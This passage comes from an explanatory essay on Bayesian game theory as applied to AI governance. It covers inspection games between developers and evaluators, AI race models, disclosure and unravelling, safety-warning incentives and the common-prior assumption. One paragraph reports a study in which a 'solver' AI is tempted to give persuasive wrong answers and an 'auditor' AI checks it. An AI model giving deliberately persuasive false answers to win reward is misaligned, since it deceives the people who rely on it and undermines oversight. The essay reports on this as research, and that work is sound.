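| False claim, no inspection | 1 | 0 |
| False claim, inspection misses it | 1 | −1 |
| False claim, inspection exposes it | −4 | 9 |

If the model is safe, an inspection finds nothing and the evaluator loses 1.

### Solving the game

Let q be the probability that a developer with a dangerous model makes a false claim. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator that hears a safety claim puts the probability of a dangerous model at

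m = 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7).

A strong evaluator expects a payoff of 0.9 × 10 × m − 1, or 9m − 1, from inspecting. Accepting the claim gives it 0, so it inspects if m is above 1/9 and is indifferent at exactly 1/9. A weak evaluator expects only 3m − 1 from inspecting, so it would inspect only if m were above 1/3. But m would be only 0.3 even if every developer with a dangerous model lied, so the weak evaluator never inspects.

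In a pure equilibrium, no player randomises, so a developer with a dangerous model would either always report it or always lie. Neither works:

1. If it always reports, every safety claim is true and no evaluator inspects. The developer could then get 1 instead of 0 by lying.
2. If it always lies, m is 0.3 and the strong evaluator inspects every claim. Since half of evaluators are strong, the developer gets caught 45% of the time and expects 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 4, or −1.25. It would do better to report.

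The developer must therefore sometimes lie and sometimes report, which it will do only if both give the same expected payoff. If the evaluator catches a false claim with probability k, lying gives (1 − k) − 4k = 1 − 5k. This equals 0, the payoff from reporting, when k = 0.2. Only the strong evaluator inspects. If it inspects with probability r, then 0.5 × 0.9 × r = 0.2, so r = 4/9.

The strong evaluator will randomise only if it is indifferent too, so m must be 1/9. Solving 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7) = 1/9 gives q = 7/24, or about 29%. This is the only equilibrium, because if the strong evaluator always or never inspected, the developer would go back to always reporting or always lying.

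Out of 2,400 models, 720 would be dangerous on average. Developers would report 510 of these and falsely claim that the other 210 are safe. Together with the true claims about the 1,680 safe models, that makes 1,890 safety claims, one in nine of them false. Strong evaluators would inspect 420 claims and expose 42 false ones, which is 20% of the 210. The other 168 dangerous models with false claims, 7% of all models, would pass as safe. Exposures would add 420 to the evaluators' total payoff, and inspections would subtract 420.

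MIT OpenCourseWare gives a way to read such results without supposing that a company rolls dice to decide whether to lie. The reading goes back to a theorem of Harsanyi's. In one example, a hundred thieves each hide a stolen object in a car's boot or cabin, and a hundred policemen can each search only one of the two. Every thief and policeman has a slight private preference for one of the places and follows it. None of them randomises, but a thief who doesn't know which policeman is coming still faces even odds. Similarly, developers might differ slightly in how much a launch is worth to them. The 7/24 with the most to gain would lie and the rest would report, and an evaluator that could not see these differences would be in the same position as if each developer randomised.

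### The effect of hidden types

In this example, some concealment can persist even though everyone is rational and understands the situation. Inspecting is worthwhile only if there is something to find. If all developers told the truth, evaluators would stop inspecting, and developers would benefit from lying again.

Concealment also depends on the evaluator not knowing whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the evaluator knew that it was, but still needed an inspection to prove it. Even a weak evaluator would then inspect after a safety claim, since it would expect a payoff of 3 − 1 = 2. The developer would get caught 60% of the time, which makes lying worth −2, so it would report. Concealment is possible in the original game only because some safety claims are true and the evaluator can't tell which.

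The developer's ignorance about the evaluator has the opposite effect. If developers knew which evaluators were weak, they would always lie to the weak ones. They would still lie to strong ones 7/24 of the time, so the average rate of lying would rise from 29% to about 65%, and the share of all models that are dangerous and pass as safe would rise from 7% to 18.5%. A weak evaluator never inspects in this example, but it still deters some lying because developers might be facing a strong one. This gives evaluators another reason to be discreet about their tests.

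### Why a bigger fine may not help

The probability of lying, 7/24, is the value that makes the evaluator indifferent, so it doesn't depend on the developer's penalty for getting caught. The table shows what happens when only the penalty changes.

| Penalty if caught | Dangerous models with a false claim | Claims a strong evaluator inspects | False claims caught | Dangerous models passing as safe, out of all models |
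|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 29% | 44% | 20% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 29% | 22% | 10% | 7.9% |
| 99 | 29% | 2% | 1% | 8.7% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 sharply reduces lying, because at 1 developers do better by lying even if every strong evaluator inspects. Raising it above 4 doesn't change how often developers lie, but evaluators inspect less, so slightly more of the dangerous models get through.

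Criminologists and economists have argued about this result for decades. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, traces the dispute to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that higher penalties reduce policing instead of crime. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen replied that this depends on special assumptions, including all-or-nothing choices and police who cannot commit to a policy in advance. Franckx kept both assumptions but let people choose among several levels of compliance. Small changes in fines then left the probabilities of the different violations unchanged, while large changes could produce a different kind of equilibrium, as happens between the first two rows of the table.

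*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) is a more recent attempt to restore the deterrent effect of penalties. It drops the assumption that players calculate an equilibrium and treats honest and criminal behaviour as strategies that spread or die out in a finite population, partly by chance. High penalties make crime more likely to die out altogether. Light penalties can also work, and the risk of crime is greatest at intermediate penalties. When inspectors are extremely rare, however, penalties stop mattering and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start. Frontier AI has few evaluators but also few developers, so it is hard to know which of these results would apply.

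Training can create the same game between two AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) set up a "solver" that is tempted to give persuasive wrong answers and an "auditor" that can check them but gives up some reward to do so. As long as checking can be worthwhile for the auditor and the punishment outweighs the solver's temptation, there is no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, how often the solver is honest depends only on the auditor's rewards, and how often the auditor checks depends only on the solver's rewards and temptation. This equilibrium is not generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues used a third program to keep adjusting both sets of rewards during training, which it can do faster than legislators can adjust fines. With a small open model, this reduced hallucinations (confident false answers) by up to 52% on programming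 benchmarks.

Cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 reduces lying in the example. The strong evaluator is then indifferent about inspecting when only one safety claim in 18 is false. The probability of lying falls to about 14%, and only 3.3% of all models are dangerous and pass as safe. If the example is a fair guide, giving evaluators desks, accounts and internal documents could achieve more than raising a fine that is already large enough to deter.

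### Beliefs after unexpected moves

In the inspection game, the evaluator acts after it hears the developer's claim. When players move in turn like this, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium can include a plan to do something foolish in a situation that never arises in that equilibrium, because that situation doesn't affect the plan's average payoff.

MIT OpenCourseWare has an example of a firm that may hire a worker of unknown ability. Once hired, an able worker prefers to work and a less able one prefers to shirk. The worker is able with probability 3/4, so in one Bayesian Nash equilibrium each type plans to do what it prefers and the firm gains by hiring. In a second equilibrium, both types plan to shirk, so the firm does not hire. Planning to shirk does not lower the able worker's payoff there, because the worker is never hired.

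Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes such plans. It specifies the players' beliefs as well as their plans, and Magazinnik's *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information* defines it by two requirements. Each player must choose its best action at every point where it might have to move, given its beliefs there. Those beliefs must also follow from the players' plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Beliefs are necessary because the older remedy, which checks each later part of a game as a game of its own, fails when types are hidden. Manea's *Game Theory* explains that nobody can analyse the later part separately without saying what the players then believe about each other's types.

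Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that had zero probability, since it would mean dividing by zero. The weakest version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief at that point. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning would help others defend themselves, but a rival might take it as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. If the laboratory's benefit from warning is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which no laboratory ever warns. The rival believes that any laboratory that did warn must be far ahead, and would respond by speeding up, but nothing contradicts this belief because no warning ever comes.

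With the numbers in Ding's illustration and no subsidy for reporting, there is also an equilibrium in which some laboratories warn and the rival speeds up after only about 11% of warnings. Game theorists choose between such equilibria by asking which type would be most likely to make the surprising move. Less advanced laboratories lose less when a rival speeds up, so they would gain from warning under a wider range of responses. Under a test called Criterion D1, the rival must therefore attribute a surprise warning to a less advanced laboratory, which rules out the silent equilibrium. The Intuitive Criterion, a weaker and better-known test, does not rule it out.

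It is unreasonable to treat a player's move as evidence of something that player did not know. The following example adapts one from Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (2025) to a developer and a regulator. A model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and neither side knows which. The developer picks a test, and the regulator sees the test and its result before approving or refusing the model. The regulator gets 0 for refusing, 1 for approving a safe model, and −2 for approving an unsafe one. The developer always wants approval.

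The developer's best choice is a test that passes every safe model and half of unsafe models. After a pass, the model is safe with probability 2/3, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it. But weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium also allows an outcome in which the developer chooses a perfectly accurate test, because the regulator would conclude from any other test that the model was certainly unsafe, even after a pass. The regulator would be better off in this equilibrium, but its belief after those other tests makes no sense, since the developer chose the test without knowing whether the model was safe. Watson proposes a condition called plain consistency, which would make the regulator apply Bayes' rule to the test result however surprising the choice of test was. Watson also complains that many applied papers use the term "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" without making clear which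 beliefs they allow.

None of this affects the inspection example. Developers with safe models always claim that they are safe, so a safety claim has positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives the evaluator a belief after hearing one. The Bayesian Nash equilibrium found above is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### What both sides had to know

In their comparison of different kinds of games, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, note that someone has to collect all of a game's inputs before using it, and that Bayesian games require more detailed payoffs than simple ones. In the inspection example, the developer and the evaluator both had to know:

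- that 30% of models are dangerous;
- that 50% of evaluators are strong, and that this is independent of the model;
- that inspections expose 90% of false claims if the evaluator is strong and 30% if it is weak;
- that a developer with a dangerous model gets 1 from an undetected false claim, −4 from an exposed one and 0 from reporting;
- that an inspection costs the evaluator 1 and an exposure is worth 10 to it;
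- that developers with safe models always say so.

The whole list also had to be common knowledge.

Some of these figures describe things that one side already knows. The developer knows whether its own model is dangerous, but it needs the 30% because the evaluator starts from that figure when judging the model. If both sides put the figure at 20% instead, developers with dangerous models would lie half the time. At 10%, inspecting would never be worthwhile, and they would always lie. The evaluator knows how strong it is but needs the 50% to predict how much the developer fears an inspection. The two sides may also assume different figures, and Harsanyi gave a numerical example of a player exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

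Several of the figures would be hard to obtain. To measure a 90% detection rate, an evaluator needs a set of models it already knows are dangerous. The developer's probability of lying depends on how much the evaluator values an exposure. That value includes the evaluator's reputation, its future access and the harm it thinks it has prevented, which the evaluator itself might struggle to quantify.

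## Published models in which a laboratory's capability is its type

Economists and political scientists have published models in which a laboratory's type is how capable it is or how far its research has got. These types are closer to what outsiders want to know about AI companies than the yes-or-no fact hidden in the inspection game, which also used invented figures. Some of these models describe races, in which a laboratory's knowledge of its rival affects how careful it is. Others describe disclosure, in which a laboratory decides what to reveal.

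### Racing against a rival of unknown capability

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. The mathematics is the same if the racers are two laboratories. Each laboratory has a capability x, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a laboratory down, so its performance is x − s. The winner deploys its technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both sides equally.

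A laboratory gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the "enmity" between the two. At η = 1, a laboratory dislikes its rival's success as much as a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win. If the performances are k₁ and k₂, the first laboratory wins with probability

e^(m k₁) / [e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂)].

Economists call this a logistic contest. The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. A laboratory with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

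Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: no laboratory knows any capabilities, even its own; each laboratory knows only its own; or all capabilities are public. Only the second case, in which capabilities are private, has hidden types in Harsanyi's sense.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already compared the same three situations for a race that the better performer always wins, which is equivalent to an infinite m. That version is simple enough to solve by hand. Let η = 1 and μ = 3.

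1. **Unknown.** Each laboratory wins half the time. A small cut in safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/3, which is worth εs/3. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. Since s is at most 1, the cost is always larger, so both choose full safety and there is no risk.
2. **Private.** Suppose the rival chooses a safety level of half its own capability, up to the maximum of 1. A laboratory with a capability x below 2 that chooses s then beats any rival whose capability is below 2(x − s). The probability of that is 2(x − s)/3, so it expects s × 2(x − s)/3, which is highest at s = x/2. The rule "half your capability" is therefore a best reply to itself, which makes it a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The average chance of disaster is 4/27, or 15%.
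3. **Public.** Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses s, the other laboratory can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. At η = 1 the loser gets nothing, so it will overtake if that leaves it any safety at all. The leader has to cut its own safety to Δ to stay ahead. The average chance of disaster is 8/27, or 30%.

The private case is mathematically the same as a sealed-bid auction, where a bidder accepts a lower chance of winning in return for a better price. Only strong laboratories have room to be careful, so a disaster is likely only if both laboratories are weak. With public information, a disaster is likely whenever the two are close in capability, however strong they are, which happens more often than both being weak.

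Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, though they noted exceptions. The table applies their formulas to three sets of numbers. The middle row uses the values from Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration.

| Range of capability, μ | Enmity, η | Risk if unknown | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
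| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

### Why decisiveness matters

All the figures in the table are for a perfectly decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main contribution was to show what happens when luck affects the outcome.

The level of safety that closely matched laboratories choose is very sensitive to decisiveness, m. If two laboratories know they are exactly level, a small cut in safety raises a laboratory's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. Both then choose s = 2/(ηm), or full safety if that number is above 1. With η = 0.9, they take full precautions at m = 2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and to 0.11 at m = 20, which means an 89% chance of disaster.

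A laboratory that doesn't know its rival's capability reacts much less to an increase in m. A higher m makes cutting safety more valuable against a nearly level rival, but it also leaves fewer possible rivals close enough for the cut to make a difference. Once m is fairly large, the two effects roughly cancel.

As m falls, the risk drops quickly if capabilities are public and slowly if they are private. Public information also has a benefit at any m, because laboratories that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. In the main illustration, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6. Even above 6, the difference isn't always large, since both risks approach about 49% as m goes to infinity. The unknown case is never riskier than the private one.

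Whether OpenAI and Anthropic made the race safer or more dangerous by publishing their loss curves depends partly on m, which is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who are confident about the pace of research probably believe m is high. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and they were putting speed ahead of safety. AI developers can predict some of the returns to extra computing power, which suggests that m is high. But they also overtake one another every few months, which suggests that a small lead does little to decide who wins.

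In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. This fits AI badly, because a laboratory in second place can also cause an accident with a model it uses internally. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety count too, and the risk rose in all three cases because each laboratory then got less of the benefit of its own caution. If capabilities are unknown and enmity is at its maximum, giving the winner's and loser's safety equal weight halves any safety level that was below the maximum.

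### What the race model takes for granted

Both laboratories have to know μ, η and m, and that capabilities are uniform and independent. Independence looks like the least realistic of these assumptions. A laboratory that has just made a breakthrough should suspect that its rivals are close to the same one, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and buy similar chips. In the model, it learns nothing about them from its own success. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m might not be common knowledge either. A laboratory that thinks small leads hardly matter might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks they matter.

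The model has not been tested on AI data. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public information and a large or small gap. Their case of private information and a large gap is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

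This is a good example of secrecy leading to a dangerous race, but it doesn't fit the model well, because the Americans were badly wrong about the Soviet Union in particular, whereas a player in the model knows the correct range of possible rivals but not which one it faces. The other three cases are the space race, South Africa's secret nuclear programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have been unwilling to risk a race. All four were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't count as a test of it.

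An experiment with human players comes closer to a test, but it used a different game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they added to the player's own risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices, but neither prediction held.

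In post hoc analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had chosen one. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, though this was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The experiment had no hidden capabilities, because players could see each other's positions, and no shared disaster, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

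### Capability that rivals see after a delay

Harsanyi's lottery draws each player's type once, so a capability modeled as a type stays fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that the races they model are too short for a state to increase its budget much. But AI companies' capabilities change within months, largely because of the companies' own choices.

Types that can change over time also complicate other models. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the type is a state's intention rather than its capability, specifically whether the United States would use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A costly promise might convince a rival government if American intentions were fixed, but it may fail if that government expects those intentions to change once the United States has the power to act on them.

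*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race without using a type space. Two firms start with capabilities that both know, and each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g below that maximum. If the more capable firm's technology goes past the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms are "pacing" when both stay at the threshold by moving at speed g.

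In the version with hidden capabilities, a firm's new work stays internal for a period L before the firm deploys it and its rival can see it. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore has a head start of L. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm is ahead by (1 − g)L and keeps that lead, so a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is impossible at any delay if the risk of disaster is low enough, and possible at any delay if the risk is high enough. In between, it works only if L is below some limit. For example, suppose that:

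- the safety threshold moves at half the firms' maximum speed;
- a year at full speed multiplies a firm's profits by 2.7 if its rival stands still, and cuts the rival's by 39%;
- firms value a dollar a year from now at 55 cents;
- the risk of disaster beyond the threshold is 26% a year.

The formula then gives a limit of about seven months. At a risk of 33% a year, the limit rises to just over two years, because a firm that cheats has more to lose.

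Each firm has private information, but neither needs a probability distribution over the other's capability. As long as both are pacing, each can work out how capable the other is because it knows the other's plan. In the intermediate range of risk, a firm that discovers its rival has been racing does best to race as well, whatever else the rival may be hiding. The result doesn't depend on a common prior over capabilities, but it requires both firms to know the model's other parameters, including L, and to agree on where the safety threshold is. These are demanding assumptions because there is no accepted measure of progress in safety. The model also hasn't been tested against data.

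Fudenberg and Koh argue that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help by shortening the delay. This seems to conflict with the finding that publicity is dangerous in a highly decisive race. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues let each laboratory choose only once, so information about a rival affects only how hard it competes. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so each has a reason to behave while the other is watching. Frontier laboratories make new decisions every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit them better, at least until one laboratory thinks the race is nearly over.

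### Why silence should give a laboratory away

The race models fix in advance who knows what, but a real laboratory can often choose to reveal its private information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a party in this position would usually have to reveal it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises their argument as a "worst-case" inference that rational consumers draw from a firm's silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them.

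The same argument works for a developer with a safety score between 0 and 100. Suppose every score is equally likely, a regulator can check any score the developer publishes, and the developer wants the regulator to expect a high score.

1. If all developers stayed silent, the regulator would expect a score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 would do better to publish.
2. The remaining silent developers would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too.
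3. The average would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on towards 0.

In the end, every developer with a score above 0 publishes it, and the regulator treats silence as a score of 0, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Economists call this process unravelling. The regulator ends up knowing the developer's type, which began as private information.

The regulator has to know the range of possible scores, that the developer has one, and that publishing it costs nothing. It also has to be as sceptical of silence as the unravelling argument requires, and experimenters have tested this assumption by studying how people interpret silence. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that unravelling is often incomplete in real markets. Makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't,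 and compulsory labels have left consumers better off. The paper also warns that AI developers can choose which benchmarks to put in their model cards.

Capability also differs from the quality of a salesman's product because developers have several audiences. A developer may want customers to think its model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities and regulators to think it is not. If customers take silence as a sign of weakness and regulators as a sign of danger, the developer cannot please both.

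### Silence from a laboratory with nothing to report

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, wanted to explain why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) notes that most theories until then had concluded that full disclosure was best whenever a manager could make a credible announcement. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) proposes that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to disclose.

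In the safety score example, suppose that 300 of 1,200 developers have no score and can't prove that they have none, and that developers with scores below 33 keep quiet. The silent group then contains the 300 without scores, whose models would average 50 if tested, and another 300 who are hiding scores that average about 17. The whole group averages 33. A developer with a score of 33 gains nothing by publishing, and one with a lower score would lose by it, so unravelling stops there.

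| Developers with no score | Scores that developers hide | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | below 33 | 50% |
| 4% | below 17 | 80% |
| 1% | below 9 | 90% |

Even if only one developer in a hundred has no score, the worst 9% of scores stay hidden. The regulator has to know the share of developers without a score, and for a new kind of AI test it would have to guess. A developer may also choose not to run a test, and its silence, though honest, is then no more reassuring than if it were hiding a score.

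Under the terms for embedded evaluators, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers then know that evidence exists, so Anthropic can't benefit from the possibility that there was nothing to report. They still shouldn't assume the worst, because the evidence could also help competitors, which gave Anthropic another reason to redact it. Dye called information "proprietary" if releasing it would affect a firm's future earnings. A laboratory with such information may stay silent even when its news is good.

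### Warnings that help a rival

Ding's model, in which a public safety warning helps others protect themselves but may prompt a rival to accelerate, is about a cost of this kind. The laboratory's type has three parts: whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. The other quantities are:

- q, the probability that a laboratory with evidence of danger is advanced;
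- u, the probability of facing an advanced laboratory that would leave the rival indifferent about accelerating;
- b, the laboratory's benefit from warning, including any reward;
- K_H and K_L, the losses to an advanced and a less advanced laboratory if the rival accelerates;
- C, the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, with every cost from 0 to C equally likely;
- a, the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.

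An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose than a less advanced one, so K_H is larger than K_L. The advanced laboratory warns if its cost is below b − K_H a, and the less advanced one warns if its cost is below b − K_L a. Let q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 5 and b = 1.5.

If the rival never accelerated, 30% of both kinds of laboratory would warn. The rival would then think a warning came from an advanced laboratory with probability 60%, which is above 40%, so it would accelerate. But if it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would never warn, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate after all. In equilibrium, just enough advanced laboratories warn to keep the rival's belief at exactly 40%:

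0.6(1.5 − 2a) / [0.6(1.5 − 2a) + 0.4(1.5 − a)] = 0.4.

This gives a = 0.54, so the rival accelerates after 54% of warnings. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 8.6% of the advanced ones warn and 19.3% of the others do. The rival fully believes the warning because it can check the evidence, but it takes into account that the most advanced laboratories are the most likely to keep quiet.

A government might try to get more warnings by rewarding them. The table shows the effect of raising b to 2 and of a different policy, giving laboratories a confidential way to report to the people who can fix the problem. In the last column, the benefit of a confidential report is 1.3, a little below the 1.5 for a public one, because it reaches fewer people.

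| | b = 1.5 | b = 2 | b = 1.5, with confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 8.6% | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| Less advanced laboratories that report | 19.3% | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 54% | 71% | 10% |
| Rival's belief that a laboratory that warns publicly is advanced | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The reward produces a third more warnings, but the rival also accelerates after more of them. Its belief about who is warning stays at 40%, because it would always accelerate above that figure and never below it. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see that they were still accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories, and might miss that the race had sped up. When laboratories can report confidentially, about half of the advanced ones that report do so. The rival then accelerates much less often after public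 warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report more.

### Rewards and accident risk

More warnings do not always reduce accidents. In Ding's numerical illustration, the protection that follows a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 0.75 times the amount that the rival's acceleration raises it. Public warnings therefore reduce accidents only if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. If the same ratio holds in the example above, raising b from 1.5 to 2 removes more than three quarters of the safety benefit, even though it produces more warnings.

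Ding also proves a more reassuring result, that voluntary warnings must reduce the risk of accidents if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory bears the burden of warning and suffers from the rival's response, so it wouldn't warn unless the protection outweighed the added danger. The proof fails if warnings bring another reward, which could include publicity. After Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". If that was even partly right, Ding's result doesn't apply to Anthropic's warning, which is the best known so far.

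The model assumes that both laboratories know every quantity in the list except the first laboratory's actual type. It also assumes they agree that the warning proves the danger and contains no direct information about progress. Anthropic's warning, however, came with benchmark results, so its rivals could see some of its progress directly. The rival's belief stays at 40% only when everyone knows its cost of accelerating. If that cost is private too, a reward raises the rival's belief, but by less than it would if the rival's behaviour stayed the same.

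The evidence for the model is thin. Shortly after Anthropic's warning, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. In a better-documented case, unrelated to safety, OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a laboratory can react quickly to signs of a rival's progress, as the model assumes.

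For a proper test, Ding suggests that an oversight body could keep a confidential log of every evaluation, including unpublished ones, and compare it with the public warnings. It could also check whether a rival had scheduled its new training runs before the warning came out. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than most to collect such records.

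## The common-prior assumption and the case for and against it

Most published models of laboratories start every player from the same probabilities. The inspection game does too: the developer and the evaluator both initially think that 30% of new AI models are dangerous. The definition of a type doesn't require a common prior, and economists have argued about the assumption ever since Harsanyi proposed it.

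Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, defines the assumption as the existence of one probability distribution over all possible situations from which each type's beliefs can be derived by applying Bayes' rule to what that type knows. The distribution must give every type a positive probability, because it would place no limits on the beliefs of a type with zero probability.

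It is easy to confuse a common prior with three weaker assumptions:

- Players are Bayesian. Each has some probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. A developer that starts from 30% and an evaluator that starts from 5% can both do this without a mistake.
- Their priors have the same support, meaning that they rule out the same things. Starting points of 30% and 5% both leave room for dangerous and safe models. An evaluator that started from 0% would have a different support, and no evidence could change its mind.
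- They know each other's beliefs. The developer may know that the evaluator starts from 5%, the evaluator may know that the developer knows, and so on. They still disagree.

A common prior implies the same support, but the players may not know what the prior is. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual arguments show at most that rational people update from the same distribution. Harsanyi's construction also requires every player to know R* and to know that the others know it.

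### Harsanyi's argument, step by step

Harsanyi defended the assumption in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968). He recommended using a common prior unless a situation gave special reasons against it, and he also extended his theory to games without one. In Aumann's summary, Harsanyi held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The full argument runs as follows:

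1. A rational person's probabilities depend only on that person's information.
2. The players are rational.
3. At some earlier point, real or imagined, they all had the same information.
4. They therefore had the same probabilities at that point. Since then they have only updated on different information, so their present beliefs come from a common prior.

Harsanyi accepted a strong version of step 1. According to *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016), Harsanyi thought that criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference could determine the right probabilities. The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. For a new AI model, the probability of danger then depends on how one lists the possibilities. It is 50% if they are "safe" and "dangerous", but 67% if they are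 "safe", "dangerous because of biology" and "dangerous because of hacking".

Hédoin adds a difficulty particular to games. Even if good criteria existed, a developer should use them to predict an evaluator's behaviour only if it believed that the evaluator used them too, and it can't use the criteria to decide whether to believe that.

Aumann once tried to support step 3 with an argument about "empty shells", which Gilboa (1992) recounts in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*. People differ in their genes and experiences, so Aumann imagined each person as an empty shell, a reasoning being that had not yet learned even its own genes. Nothing would distinguish one shell from another, so they would all have the same prior. Aumann left the argument out of the published version of his paper because he had found a flaw. Two shells can contain the same sentences and still disagree, if one of the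 sentences is "I am smarter than the other". In the same way, two laboratories that both believe "we are more careful than our rival" disagree, because "we" refers to a different laboratory in each case.

Gilboa also objected that the argument requires an explanation for disagreement but not for agreement. One could just as well ask why different people should ever start from the same probabilities.

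Many economists defend the common-prior assumption on practical grounds. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* describes their worry that a modeller who can choose each player's prior freely can produce almost any outcome. This is a good reason for modellers to be careful, but it has no bearing on what developers and evaluators believe. Economists also let players' tastes differ, which gives a modeller much the same freedom.

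Hédoin also discusses the economist Herbert Gintis's proposal that people have common priors because they have a common culture. This seems the most promising defence of the assumption for frontier AI, where developers and evaluators hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. It works less well for regulators. It also makes the common prior an empirical claim about a particular community, which might be false, rather than a requirement of rationality.

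### Probabilities and tastes

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their prior probabilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of decisions, a person's choices reveal both how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is. Savage's axioms don't require two people to have the same values or the same probabilities.

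One possible answer is that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be wrong, as when a used-car buyer ignores the sales records. But frontier AI has no such records, so if a developer puts the probability that a model has some capability at 5% and an evaluator puts it at 30%, both may have only their judgement to rely on.

### Gul's objection and Aumann's reply

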